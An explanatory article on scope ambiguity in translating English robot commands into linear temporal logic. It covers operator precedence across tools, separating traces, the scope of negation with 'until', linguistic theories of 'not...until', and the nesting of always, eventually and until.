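# Operator-scope ambiguity when translating English commands into temporal logic

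## When does a command have more than one temporal-logic reading?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and roboticists have since used it to instruct machines. A person or a program translates an English command into an LTL formula, and a planner finds behaviour that makes the formula true. The formula has exactly one meaning, but the English may have more. "Do not ring the bell until the door opens" can mean that a robot must keep the bell silent before the door opens, or that it must not ring the bell continuously until then. The two translations contain the same operators and basic statements, arranged differently.

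### Traces and operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of states, one for each time step. Each state lists the atomic propositions that are true at that step. An atomic proposition is a basic statement with no reference to time. Spot, a software library for LTL, gives "the door is open" and "the light is on" as examples. Traces normally run for ever, so we can write one by putting each state in curly brackets and saying which state repeats at the end. For example, "{light}, {door}, then { } for ever" means that the light is on for the first step, the door is open for the second, and neither proposition is true after that.

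| Formula | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false at that step | ¬bell: the bell is silent |
| p ∧ q | p and q are both true | door ∧ light: the door is open and the light is on |
| p ∨ q | at least one of them is true | door ∨ bell: the door is open, or the bell is ringing, or both |
| p → q | p is false or q is true | door → light: if the door is open, the light is on |
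| X p | p is true at the next step | X bell: the bell rings at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step | F door: the door is open at some point |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step | G light: the light is always on |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | light U door: the light stays on until the door opens, and the door does open |
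| p W q | p U q is true, or p is true for ever | light W door: the light stays on until the door opens, if it ever does |

Several of these operators are shorthand for others. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that translates English into LTL with language models. The paper starts from ¬, ∧, X and U, and defines F p as "true U p" and G p as ¬F¬p.

With the strong until operator, U, the formula p U q is true whenever q is true at the first step, regardless of p. It also places no constraint on p after q has held, so "light U door" does not require the light to go off when the door opens. Weak until, W, differs from U only on traces where q never happens. If the light stays on forever and the door never opens, "light W door" is true but "light U door" is false. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements,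 defines p W q as (G p) ∨ (p U q).

### Scope as nesting

Each operator applies to a formula, called its scope, which may contain other operators. Scope is easiest to see in a tree, where it is everything below the operator. Let a be "the bell is ringing" and b "the robot is at the door".

```
  G(a → F b)            (G a) → (F b)

      G                       →
      |                     /   \
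      →                    G     F
    /   \                  |     |
   a     F                 a     b
         |
         b
```

In the left-hand tree, G applies to everything else, so at every step, if the bell is ringing, the robot must be at the door then or later. In the right-hand tree, G applies only to a, so the formula requires a visit to the door only if the bell rings at every step forever.

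In the trace "{a}, then { } for ever", the bell rings once and the robot never goes to the door. This trace violates G(a → F b) at the first step, but it satisfies (G a) → (F b) because the bell does not ring for ever, so the condition G a is false.

### What a missing bracket does

When a formula is written on one line, brackets show its tree structure. If the writer omits them, the parser (the part of a tool that turns text into a tree) groups the formula by operator precedence, which is how tightly each operator binds to its neighbours. Jackson (2023) ranks the operators from tightest to loosest in the lecture slides *Linear Temporal Logic*, with X, F, G and ¬ first, then U and W, then ∧ and ∨, and finally →. His example is F p ∧ G q → ¬p U r, which means ((F p) ∧ (G q)) → ((¬p) U r).

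By the same order of precedence, G a → F b means (G a) → (F b). Someone who wants the robot to answer every ring but leaves out one pair of brackets writes the much weaker formula, and gets no error message because it is well formed. The prompt that Cosler and colleagues give to language models contains this mistake. It translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as G r → F g, which by Jackson's order requires a grant only if r is always true. Elsewhere in the paper, they include the brackets when writing the same kind of requirement.

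Jackson's order is common but not universal, so the place to check is the documentation of the tool that will read the formula. In *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, a draft proposal for a shared syntax, Favorito (2021) attributes the differences between grammars to a lack of coordination among parser writers. Some of these differences are large. TuLiP's *Specifications*, in the manual for a controller-design toolbox, ranks U above G. In *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2*, which defines a file format for similar tools, Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier (2023) rank U below even →. SRI's *LTL -> Büchi Automata* (2002), the help page of a translator, puts G, F and U on the same level.

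A chain of a single operator can also have more than one reading. Spot's *Common input and output options for LTL/PSL formulas* says that Spot parses a U b U c as a U (b U c), whereas Spin, a program that checks models of software against formulas, parses it as (a U b) U c. Spin's *LTL*, a manual page from 1997, confirms that Spin groups from the left. One manual for the checker NuSMV groups chains of → from the right, and another groups them from the left.

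| Text without brackets | One parse | Another parse | Trace that satisfies only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p U q | (G p) U q: Jackson, Favorito, Jacobs and colleagues | G(p U q): TuLiP | {q}, then { } for ever |
| a → b U c | a → (b U c): Jackson, Favorito, TuLiP, SRI | (a → b) U c: Jacobs and colleagues | { } for ever |
| a U b U c | a U (b U c): Spot, Favorito, Jacobs and colleagues | (a U b) U c: Spin, TuLiP, SRI | {a}, {c}, then { } for ever |
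| a → b → c | a → (b → c): Favorito, Jacobs and colleagues, SRI | (a → b) → c: TuLiP | { } for ever |

The five full rankings (Jackson's, Favorito's, TuLiP's, SRI's and that of Jacobs and colleagues) agree on two points that matter a good deal for commands. Under all five, G a → F b means (G a) → (F b), and ¬p U q means (¬p) U q.

The simplest remedy is to write every bracket. Jacobs and colleagues require this in the basic version of their format and rely on precedence only in the full version. Spot prints brackets around U by default because tools disagree on how to group it. Another remedy is prefix notation, which puts each operator in front of the formulas it applies to and needs no brackets. G(a → F b) becomes "G → a F b", and (G a) → (F b) becomes "→ G a F b". *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents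 a system that turns spoken-style directions into LTL for robots. Its translation models produce prefix formulas because these need no brackets.

### What counts as a scope ambiguity

A command has a scope ambiguity when its wording allows two or more readings that use the same atomic propositions and operators but nest them differently and are true of different traces. When a formula omits brackets, a tool's parser picks one tree by a documented rule, but English has no such rule. For example, "do not ring the bell until the door opens" can be read as (¬bell) U door or as ¬(bell U door). If the bell never rings and the door never opens, the first formula is false and the second is true, because U requires the door to open eventually.

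Some commands are ambiguous because a word or phrase has two senses, which needs a different fix from scope ambiguity. "Leave the light on until the door opens" may or may not require the door to open eventually, so "until" may be U or W, but the tree has the same shape either way. Cosler and colleagues found a similar case when they asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate automatically. One expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), that is, b now or one step later. The tool produced G(a → X X b), which puts b exactly two steps later. The formulas reflect different meanings of "in the next two steps", and rearranging brackets would not resolve the difference. At least 9 of the 36 sentences they collected were ambiguous in some way.

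A command can also be ambiguous because it omits details. Another of the experts' sentences, "*a* holds in every fifth step", does not specify where the count begins or whether *a* may hold in between. The expert's formula requires *a* at the first step and forbids it at the two steps after each occurrence, but a reader could not infer either choice from the English.

Some translations are wrong. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the nl2spec tool first gave G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to be true at every step. No reading of the sentence requires a to hold at all. Whether the English sentence supports a formula has to be settled before any logical comparison, because otherwise every translation error would count as an ambiguity.

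### The separating-trace test

When an English command seems to allow two formulas, they are different readings only if some trace satisfies one and violates the other (a separating trace). If no such trace exists, the formulas are logically equivalent and the translator can use either.

The two obvious groupings of "a holds until b holds or always a holds", (a U b) ∨ (G a) and a U (b ∨ G a), are equivalent, although Cosler and colleagues present the sentence as an ambiguity of operator precedence that needs human supervision. If the second formula is true, a holds up to some step at which either b is true, which gives a U b, or a is true from there on, which gives G a. If the first is true, either a U b holds, and the second follows directly, or G a holds, and b ∨ G a is already true at the first step. Both formulas are equivalent to a W b, an identity that Specification Patterns lists,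 so choosing between them doesn't change the command's meaning.

A separating trace for φ1 and φ2 satisfies either φ1 ∧ ¬φ2 or φ2 ∧ ¬φ1. If no trace satisfies the first formula, one may still satisfy the second, as in the pair from the trees, where φ1 is G(a → F b) and φ2 is (G a) → (F b).

- φ1 ∧ ¬φ2: the negation of φ2 requires a at every step and b at none. But a is then true at the first step, so φ1 requires b at some point. No trace can do both.
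- φ2 ∧ ¬φ1: the negation of φ1 requires a step at which a is true and from which b never is. The trace "{a}, then { } for ever" does this and satisfies φ2 as well.

So φ1 is strictly stronger, and any behaviour that satisfies it also satisfies φ2. A robot that follows φ1 when φ2 was meant does more than it had to but breaks no rule. If it follows φ2 when φ1 was meant, it leaves the bell unanswered. With other pairs, neither formula is the cautious choice, because each allows something that the other forbids. For example, "{a}, {c}, then { } for ever" satisfies a U (b U c) and violates (a U b) U c, while "{b}, {a}, {b, c}, then { } for ever" does the opposite.

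Software can do the search by converting φ1 ∧ ¬φ2 into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying the formula, and checking whether it accepts any trace. If it does, at least one accepted trace ends in a repeating loop, which a person can read. The tool Spot tests formulas for implication and equivalence, and Liu and colleagues used its equivalence check to keep formulas from their training data out of a test set. Some tools also show users the separating traces.

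Whether two formulas differ depends on which traces are considered. On infinite traces, ¬X a and X ¬a are equivalent, so the order of "not" and "next" does not matter. For finite traces, Jacobs and colleagues count X p as true at the last step whatever p is, since there is no next step to check. A single-state trace therefore satisfies X ¬a but violates ¬X a. The physical setting can also remove a difference. If two formulas differ only on traces where the robot is in the kitchen and the hall at once, no real robot will produce such a trace, and one can add the condition "never in both" to the search.

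### What a robot does with the formula

Liu and colleagues' system turns a command about a shop and a bank into "Go to A, but only after visiting B", and then into F A ∧ (¬A U B). A Büchi automaton for the formula tracks whether the robot has yet to visit the bank, has visited it, or has reached the shop. The planner combines this automaton with a Markov decision process, which models the places the robot can be in and the likely effects of its actions, and computes a policy for satisfying the formula in the combined model. Reinforcement-learning methods that take an LTL formula as the task can use the same translation.

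Nothing in this procedure checks the formula against the English command. If ¬(A U B) replaces ¬A U B, a robot that starts at neither place satisfies that half of the formula before it moves. It can then drive straight to the shop without ever visiting the bank, and the planner would still report success. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people misunderstand LTL, stress that there is no safeguard against a property that its own author has misread. They began the work after a research talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

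## What does "not" apply to in a command with "until", "always" or "eventually"?

In "do not ring the bell until the door opens", "not" can apply to the ringing alone or to everything that follows it. On the narrow reading, the bell stays silent until the door opens. This is written (¬bell) U door if "until" implies that the door must eventually open, and (¬bell) W door if it doesn't. The wide reading, ¬(bell U door), only forbids ringing the bell continuously until the door opens. The narrow reading is natural here, but other verbs favour the wide one.

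### Narrow and wide negation on four traces

The table gives the value of each formula on four traces, counting the first step as step 0.

| Trace | (¬bell) U door | (¬bell) W door | ¬(bell U door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bell is silent and the door never opens: { } for ever | false | true | true |
| The bell rings once at step 0 and the door opens at step 2: {bell}, { }, {door}, then { } for ever | false | false | true |
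| The bell is silent and the door opens at step 1: { }, {door}, then { } for ever | true | true | true |
| The door is open at step 0: {door}, then { } for ever | true | true | false |

The single early ring breaks the ban on ringing, so both narrow formulas are false. The wide formula is true because the bell stops ringing at step 1, before the door opens. In the other trace, the door is open at step 0, which makes both narrow formulas true. It also makes bell U door true whatever the bell does, so the wide formula is false and nothing the robot does can change that. Neither reading therefore implies the other.

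However, a trace can satisfy the narrow reading and violate the wide one only if the door is open at step 0. To violate the wide reading, a trace must satisfy bell U door. If the door is closed at step 0, this requires the bell to be ringing at step 0, which breaks the narrow reading. So when the door starts closed, as it presumably does when people give this command, the narrow reading is stricter. A robot that follows it will also satisfy the wide reading, but a robot that follows the wide reading may ring the bell before the door opens.

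### What the wide reading permits

The wide reading is hard to understand while the negation stands outside the brackets. An equivalence moves it inside:

¬(p U q) ≡ (¬q) W (¬p ∧ ¬q)

To derive it, suppose that p U q is false. There are two cases.

- If q never holds, then ¬q holds for ever, which satisfies the W formula.
- If q does hold at some point, take the first step at which it does. Since p U q is false, p must fail at some earlier step. At that earlier step q is false too, and q has been false all along, so (¬q) U (¬p ∧ ¬q) is true and the W formula follows.

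In the other direction, suppose the W formula is true. If q never holds, p U q is false. Otherwise, p and q are both false at some step, and q has not held before it. Any step where q holds must come after that step, where p is false, so p U q is false.

For the bell, the formula becomes (¬door) W (¬bell ∧ ¬door). This means that either the door never opens, or the bell is silent for at least one step before the door opens. A robot can satisfy this by staying silent for a single step and then ringing non-stop until someone opens the door. It can even ring at every step if the door never opens.

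Logicians have a separate operator for this pattern, R or "release", which is the dual of until. The formula p R q is true when q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never does. ¬(p U q) is equivalent to (¬p) R (¬q).

Weak until has a similar equivalence, ¬(p W q) ≡ (¬q) U (¬p ∧ ¬q), but this one requires a moment when p and q are both false. U is normally stricter than W. An outer negation reverses this, because ¬(bell W door) rules out endless ringing while the door stays closed and ¬(bell U door) allows it.

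### Verbs for lasting states

"Do not keep the heater on until the guests arrive" has the same structure as the bell command, but its most natural reading is the wide one. The speaker wants the heater off for at least part of the time before the guests arrive. If "heater" means "the heater is on" and "guests" means "the guests arrive at this step", the narrow reading is (¬heater) W guests, and the wide one is ¬(heater U guests) or ¬(heater W guests).

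In "do not keep the heater on until the guests arrive", "not" can apply to the whole instruction, partly because "keep the heater on until the guests arrive" makes sense by itself. "Leave the room until the guests arrive" doesn't make sense if leaving means walking out, because walking out takes only a moment. So in "do not leave the room until the guests arrive", "not" can apply only to "leave the room".

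Condoravdi's *Punctual Until as a Scalar NPI* shows the same contrast. "He wasn't angry until the very end of the ordeal" can mean that he stayed calm throughout, or that he was angry at first and calmed down part of the way through. If "wasn't angry" becomes "didn't become angry", only the first reading remains. "Ring" can describe a single ring or continuous ringing, and only continuous ringing can last until a door opens.

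The verb "keep" is a second reason against the narrow reading, (¬heater) W guests, because it suggests that the heater is already on. If the heater is on at step 0, that formula is false before the robot can act, unless the guests arrive at that same step. "Do not have the heater on until the guests arrive" does not suggest that the heater is already on, and seems to favour the narrow reading.

If the guests cancel, ¬(heater U guests) lets the heater run for ever, which a host worried about the bill would not want. ¬(heater W guests) requires the heater to be off at some point, but it allows the robot to switch it off for one step and then on again. A host who wants the heater to go off before the guests arrive and stay off until they do needs a longer formula: (¬guests) U (¬guests ∧ ((¬heater) W guests)).

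### "Not always" and "not eventually"

Negation is simpler with "always" and "eventually", because the four ways of placing it produce only two meanings. ¬G p and F ¬p are equivalent, and both mean that p is false at some step. ¬F p and G ¬p are also equivalent, and both mean that p is false at every step.

| Meaning | With "always" | With "eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| The light is off at some step | ¬G light | F ¬light |
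| The light is never on | G ¬light | ¬F light |

The trace "{light}, then { } for ever" separates the two rows because the light is off at some step but on at step 0. A light that is never on must also be off at some step, so "never on" is the stricter meaning in both columns. It comes from the narrow negation with "always" and from the wide negation with "eventually".

English word order often shows what "not" applies to. "The light must not always be on" is ¬G light, and "the light must eventually not be on" is F ¬light. Commands are harder to interpret when the time phrase comes at the end. "The light must not be on at all times" and "the light must not be on eventually" may each mean either that the light must be off at some point or that it must never be on.

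Choosing the stricter formula is safe as long as the command stands alone. If another command needs the light on for a while, G ¬light makes the two impossible to satisfy together, while ¬G light leaves room for both. (Negation raises a similar question with "and": "do not open the door and ring the bell" may forbid both actions or only the combination.)

### One "until" or two?

Linguists have argued since the 1960s about how "not" and "until" combine. "Hana was home until nine" and "Hana wasn't home until nine" are both good English. "Hana didn't leave until nine" is too, but "Hana left until nine" is not. The two main explanations for this put the negation in different places.

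On the one-"until" account, which Mittwoch (1977) and de Swart (1996) defended, "until" always describes something that lasts. As Staniszewski summarises it in *Until-phrases as obligatory free choice items*, "until" needs a description that holds over every part of a period whenever it holds over the whole period. Being at home meets this requirement, but leaving does not. Not leaving also meets it, because someone who does not leave between eight and nine does not leave during any part of that hour. "Until" can therefore combine with "not leave", which puts the negation inside the scope of "until", as in (¬leave) U nine. With a lasting state, "not" can go inside or outside that scope, so the sentence is ambiguous.

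In de Swart's version, negation takes a kind of event and returns the longest state that contains no such event, according to Giannakidou's *UNTIL, Aspect, and Negation*.

Karttunen (1974), in *Until*, argued instead that "until" is two words that sound alike. One describes duration, as in "home until nine". The other goes with momentary events and is a negative polarity item, an expression such as "ever" that normally needs a negation nearby. Condoravdi and Francez (2018), in *Liminal Until*, explain that this second "until" means the same as "before", so "Mary didn't get home until noon" asserts that she did not get home before noon. The sentence also presupposes, or takes for granted, that she got home at noon or earlier. Together these imply that she got home at noon.

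Karttunen puts the negation outside "before", which gives the same ban as a negation inside "until", not the wide reading of the bell command. For example, "The robot leaves before the guests arrive" is (¬guests) U (leave ∧ ¬guests). Its negation means that the robot does not leave at any step before they arrive, which is (¬leave) W guests. In the linguistic literature, "negation takes wide scope" can therefore describe either this ban or the wide reading.

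#### The evidence from reports

The strongest evidence that "until" is two different words comes from which implications a speaker can cancel. Staniszewski points out that a speaker can follow "Hana was home until 9" with "I don't know if she left later". The same continuation sounds wrong after "Hana didn't leave until 9", because that sentence already implies that she left. If "not leave" were just another lasting state, like being home, both sentences should allow the continuation.

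Giannakidou repeats an example of Karttunen's where the implication is absurd. "Nancy remained a spinster until she died" is fine, but "Nancy didn't get married until she died" is odd because it seems to imply that she married at the moment of death. Some speakers hear it differently. *Not...until*, a summary of replies on a linguistics mailing list, reports that the favoured reading of a similar sentence is that Mary was still a spinster on her deathbed.

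Greek has *mexri* for states that last until a certain time and *para monon*, literally "but only", for events that do not happen until then. Giannakidou shows that *mexri* cannot go with the ordinary past tense of "did not arrive", although it should be able to if negation turned arriving into a state. Condoravdi accepts that there are two words but reports exceptions, such as "has not exploded until now", where *mexri* is acceptable. She leaves the full pattern unexplained. In *Not…Until across European Languages*, de Swart, Tellings and Walchli (2022) found many more constructions in seven languages than earlier work had led them to expect.

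Giannakidou also tests negation in commands. She argues that "Know the answer!" is unacceptable because commands do not combine with states. Since "Don't read the letter!" is acceptable, she concludes that negation cannot have turned reading into a state. The argument is weaker than it looks for English, where "stay quiet" and "keep the heater on" are acceptable commands about states.

#### Later accounts

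Condoravdi combines the two explanations. She keeps two words "until" but lets the durative one go inside or outside the negation. "He wasn't there until six and he may not have shown up at all" is coherent, but the same continuation after "he didn't come until six" is not. So "he wasn't there until six" must have a reading that says he was absent before six without implying that he came. "He wasn't angry until the end" then has three readings: he stayed calm up to the end, he became angry only at the end, or he was angry for only part of the time. Giannakidou holds that the English simple past allows the first reading only if it also implies that he became angry, so even linguists who accept two words "until" disagree about what such sentences can mean.

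Declerck, in *The Problem of Not ... Until* (1995), treats "not until" as a single unit that means roughly "only at". On this account, someone who says "he didn't leave until yesterday" takes for granted that he left yesterday and asserts that he did not leave earlier. Condoravdi objects that this assumes too much, because "I wish he hadn't left until yesterday" implies that he left before yesterday without implying that he left again yesterday.

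Staniszewski returns to a single "until", but without making negation part of its meaning. "Until nine" starts out meaning "at some time before nine". Under "not", this gives "at no time before nine". In a positive sentence it strengthens to "throughout the time before nine", which is impossible for leaving. By saying only that Hana did not leave before nine, the speaker implies that she did leave within some longer period. *The Complex Beauty of Boundary Adverbials* (Iatridou and Zeijlstra, 2019) also gives a unified account.

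The claim that the second "until" needs a negation also has problems. Condoravdi and Francez give the example "Hundreds died until the government intervened", which has no negation and does not describe a single lasting state. They still favour treating "until" as two words, but argue that the second marks some kind of change. MacDonald and Ürögdi (2011), in *Against stativizing negation, expletive negation and NPI-until*, argue that negation does not create states and that "until" does not depend on negation.

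### What the accounts predict for commands

Nearly all the examples in this dispute are reports about the past, so predictions about commands extend the theories. The table compares the three accounts that differ most clearly about scope. It uses W throughout, which leaves open whether the guests must arrive.

| Account | "Do not leave until the guests arrive" | "Do not have the heater on until the guests arrive" |
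|---|---|---|
| One "until", negation inside or outside (Mittwoch, de Swart) | (¬leave) W guests | (¬heater) W guests, or ¬(heater W guests) |
| Two "untils", negation always outside (Karttunen) | (¬leave) W guests, taking for granted that the robot leaves by the time the guests arrive | No switching on before the guests arrive, or ¬(heater W guests) |
| Two "untils", negation inside or outside the durative one (Condoravdi) | (¬leave) W guests, taking for granted that the robot leaves at some point | Any of the three readings above |

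All three accounts read the ban on leaving the same way, and none offers ¬(leave W guests). So when the verb describes a momentary event, a translator can choose the narrow formula without deciding which account is right. When the verb describes a lasting state, all three accounts also allow the wide reading, and the sentence alone may not show which reading is intended.

Karttunen's account also makes the choice of atomic proposition important when a command describes a state. On one of his readings, "have the heater on" means "come to have it on", so the command bans switching it on. A heater that was already running could then stay on without breaking the command, although leaving it on would violate (¬heater) W guests.

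### Must the event happen, and does the ban end?

If "Hana didn't leave until nine" implies that Hana left, "do not leave until the guests arrive" might require the robot to leave. The command has three possible formulas.

- (¬leave) W guests only forbids leaving before the guests arrive.
- ((¬leave) W guests) ∧ F leave also requires the robot to leave at some point. This corresponds to Condoravdi's account of reports, in which the event happens at the stated time or later. She treats "at that time and no later" as an inference that speakers can cancel, as in "he didn't wake up until at least nine".
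- (¬leave) U (guests ∧ leave) requires the robot to leave just as the guests arrive. This corresponds to the accounts of Karttunen and Declerck.

If the guests arrive and the robot stays forever, the trace satisfies only the plain ban. If the robot leaves one step after they arrive, the trace also satisfies the formula with F leave, but not the strictest formula.

A command with "not" and "until" seems only to ban the action before the "until" event, without requiring it afterward. "Do not leave until the guests arrive, and stay all evening if you like" is coherent, although the report "The robot did not leave until the guests arrived, and it stayed all evening" is not. The speaker probably assumes the robot will want to leave at some point but does not order it to. If the speaker does want the robot to leave, it is better to state that as a separate command.

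"Until" also doesn't require the robot to ring the bell after the ban ends. With lasting states, speakers can withdraw the suggestion that the state ends. Condoravdi and Francez describe a lake that was warm until early September and then stayed warm until December. Similarly, a robot that never rings the bell satisfies (¬bell) U door as long as the door opens. The formula doesn't restrict ringing afterwards, but it cannot express permission to ring, because a trace records only what happens. If another command forbids ringing at all times, the two are compatible, and the robot must never ring the bell.

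The formula (¬bell) U door allows the bell to ring at the step when the door opens. Giannakidou's definition of the durative "until" includes the end point in the period, so someone who sleeps until midnight is still asleep at midnight. The formula that matches this definition is (¬bell) U (door ∧ ¬bell), which also forbids ringing at the step when the door opens but allows it from the next step.

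The command also leaves open whether the door has to open. Condoravdi (2010), in *NPI licensing in temporal clauses*, argues that temporal clauses carry presuppositions. On that view, the speaker of the bell command assumes that the door will open rather than ordering it, which favours W. A planner that receives (¬bell) U door must make sure that the door opens, and if the robot has a working arm, it may open the door itself. The conditional (F door) → ((¬bell) U door) removes that requirement, but it also lets the robot ring the bell freely if the door never opens. (¬bell) W door doesn't require the robot to get the door open, and it keeps the bell silent for as long as the door stays closed.

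## Which of "always", "eventually" and "until" governs the others?

"Always", "eventually" and "until" can each fall inside another's scope, and the order changes what a command requires. For example, a light that blinks forever obeys "the light must always come on eventually" but not "the light must eventually be on always".

### "Always eventually" and "eventually always"

G F light means that at every step, the light is on then or later, so it is on infinitely often. F G light means that from some step onward, the light is always on.

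F G light is strictly stronger than G F light. If the light stays on from some point, every step is followed by one where it is on, so F G light implies G F light. The converse fails on the trace that alternates {light} and { } forever. From any step, the light is on within one step, so G F light is true, but the light keeps going off, so F G light is false.

G F light doesn't limit how long the light can stay off between the times it is on. If the light is on only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the gaps keep doubling and the formula is still true. A robot told to "always eventually return to the charger" could stay away for a year without violating the command. F G light likewise sets no deadline for when the light must come on and stay on. Watching for a finite time can never show that either formula is true or false, because later behavior could still make it true or false.

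Longer stacks of "always" and "eventually" add no new meanings. In lecture slides on LTL, Katoen (2019) lists the equivalences F G F p ≡ G F p and G F G p ≡ F G p, and repeating the same operator has no effect either. Every stack therefore reduces to G p, F G p, G F p or F p, ordered from strictest to weakest. Moving an outer "not" inward turns G F into F G and F G into G F, so ¬G F bell is equivalent to F G ¬bell. The command "the bell must not keep ringing again and again for ever" therefore requires silence from some point on, whereas G F ¬bell requires only infinitely many silent steps.

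### When the trace ends

On finite traces, G F p and F G p are equivalent. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that both mean only that p is true in the last state.

- At the last step, "now or later" can only mean now, so G F p requires p there. If p is true there, every earlier step has a later step with p, so nothing more is necessary.
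- F G p requires p from some step to the end, which includes the last step. That step can also be the starting point, so p at the last step is enough.

A blinking light satisfies both formulas if the trace ends while it is on, and neither if the trace ends while it is off. If a robot works for an hour and stops, and the translator turns "keep checking the window" into G F check, a single check at the final step satisfies the formula. The collapse affects only direct nesting. As De Giacomo and Vardi note, G(p → F q) keeps a useful meaning on finite traces, so it can still require a robot to answer every ring of a bell before the trace ends.

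*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes a mistake in the other direction, using the example of translating "Green is on in the final state" as F(G(green)) in LTL on infinite traces. An infinite trace has no final state, so no LTL formula expresses the sentence. F(G(green)) means that from some point on, green stays on for ever.

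### "Always" and "until": the two grants

Cosler and colleagues introduce their tool with a requirement about two processes that share a resource. The requirement begins "Globally, grant 0 and grant 1 do not hold at the same time" and ends "until it is allowed". The tool translates this as G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a), where g0 and g1 are the grants and a is the permission, and Cosler and colleagues call the translation correct.

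If "ban" stands for ¬(g0 ∧ g1), the formula is G(ban U a), which requires ban U a to be true at every step.

- At any step, ban U a requires permission then or later. Permission must therefore come infinitely often, which is G F a.
- At a step without permission, ban U a requires the ban to hold. The ban therefore returns whenever permission lapses, which is G(a ∨ ban).

These two conditions are also enough. If permission always comes again, and the ban holds at every step without it, then from any step the ban lasts until the next permission. So:

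G(ban U a) ≡ (G F a) ∧ G(a ∨ ban)

Without the outer G, the formula is ban U a, so the first permission ends the ban for good and permission need not come again. Keeping G but replacing U with W gives G(ban W a), which is equivalent to G(a ∨ ban). Under this formula, the ban returns whenever permission lapses, but permission need never be given.

| Trace | G(ban U a) | ban U a | G(ban W a) |
|---|---|---|---|
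| Permission comes once and the grants never coincide: {a}, then { } for ever | false | true | true |
| Permission lapses at step 1 and the grants coincide: {a}, {g0, g1}, then {a} for ever | false | true | false |
| Permission never comes and the grants never coincide: { } for ever | false | false | true |
| The grants coincide only with permission: { }, then {a, g0, g1} for ever | true | true | true |

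In support of the translation, "Globally" and the comma after it suggest that G governs the rest of the sentence, and a ban that returns is plausible for a shared resource. The demand for endless permission is harder to find in the English, and it could make the requirement impossible to meet. If someone outside the system gives permission, no controller can guarantee that they will keep giving it. The prompt may have encouraged this nesting, since its first worked example also starts with "Globally" and contains "until".

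Bans that return each time a starting event recurs are common in verification work. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 formal requirements and sorted them by pattern and by the stretch of the execution they cover. (They call this stretch a "scope", which is different from the scope of an operator.) Of the 85 requirements that forbid something, 41 apply throughout the execution, 5 end at the first occurrence of some event, and 27 return each time a starting event recurs. These counts are only weak evidence of what people mean in everyday commands.

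The standard formulas for both kinds of ban don't require permission ever to be given. For "P is false before R", Specification Patterns gives F R → (¬P U R), and this formula is true if R never happens. For "after Q until R", it gives G(Q ∧ ¬R → (¬P W R)), which uses the weak until, so it doesn't require R either. If Q is "permission is absent", R is "permission is present" and P is "both grants hold", the second formula simplifies to G(a ∨ ban). That is probably the best formula for the grants if the ban is meant to return.

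"Globally" could also govern the ban alone, giving (G ban) U a. If permission is absent at step 0, the grants can then never coincide, even after permission arrives, so "until it is allowed" would have almost no point. For the same reason, someone who says "always keep the light on until the door opens" is unlikely to mean (G light) U door. "Always" may only add emphasis here, in which case light U door is enough.

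### How "eventually" can erase "until"

Suppose a translator turns "eventually, keep the light on until the door opens" into F(light U door). The light then drops out of the requirement altogether:

F(p U q) ≡ F q

F(p U q) is equivalent to F q. If p U q is true at some step, q is true then or later. Conversely, if q is true at some step, p U q is true at that same step, whatever the value of p. When p is "the light is on" and q is "the door opens", "eventually" lets the robot start the "until" at the moment the door opens, so the light never has to be on. For example, the trace "{ }, {door}, then { } for ever" satisfies the formula.

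Weak until preserves a little more of the condition on the light. F(light W door) is equivalent to (F G light) ∨ (F door), so the light matters only if the door never opens.

Requiring the light to be on while the door is still closed, as in F(light ∧ ¬door ∧ (light U door)), hardly helps, because the robot can satisfy this by switching the light on for just the one step before the door opens. A speaker who wants more has to say when the light should come on. If the bell has to ring, "From the first ring of the bell, keep the light on until the door opens" becomes (¬bell) U (bell ∧ (light U door)), and the robot can no longer delay switching the light on once the bell has rung.

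Putting "eventually" inside "until" gives (F light) U door, which is stricter than F door but has an odd meaning. At every step before the door opens, the light must be on at that step or a later one, which can come after the door has opened.

| Trace | F(light U door) | (F light) U door |
|---|---|---|
| The light never comes on: { }, {door}, then { } for ever | true | false |
| The light comes on after the door opens: { }, {door}, {light}, then { } for ever | true | true |
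| The light goes off too early: {light}, { }, {door}, then { } for ever | true | false |

The formula for "the light comes on before the door opens" is (¬door) U (light ∧ ¬door), not (F light) U door. The correct formula, like W, does not require the door to open.

Putting "eventually" on the right of "until" also makes the left side irrelevant. If q ever happens, F q is already true at step 0, so p U (F q) is true there whatever p is, and the formula reduces to F q. Greenman and colleagues give F(blue) U F(blue) as a mistaken translation of "Blue is on in at least two states". This formula is equivalent to F blue, so one blue state satisfies it. They label the error "Trace Split U", apparently because the writer imagines that U cuts the trace into two parts with a blue state in each. A correct translation is F(blue ∧ X F blue).

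By the same reduction, F(p U q) and (F p) U (F q) are both equivalent to F q under the usual definition of U. Katoen's slides mistakenly list the two formulas as not equivalent.

### One "until" after another

"Stay in the hall until the bell rings until the guests arrive" is awkward English, but it allows two nestings.

- hall U (bell U guests) describes successive phases. The robot is in the hall, then the bell rings continuously, and then the guests arrive.
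- (hall U bell) U guests applies "stay in the hall until the bell rings" at every step before the guests arrive. After a ring stops, the robot must be back in the hall until the next one.

The formulas (hall U bell) U guests and hall U (bell U guests) have different truth values on the trace {hall}, {bell}, {hall}, {bell}, {guests}, then { } for ever. The first is true because at each of the four steps before the guests arrive, either the bell is ringing or the robot is in the hall and the bell rings at the next step. The second is false because, counting from step 0, bell U guests first holds at step 3, and the robot is not in the hall at every step before that. It is absent at step 1.
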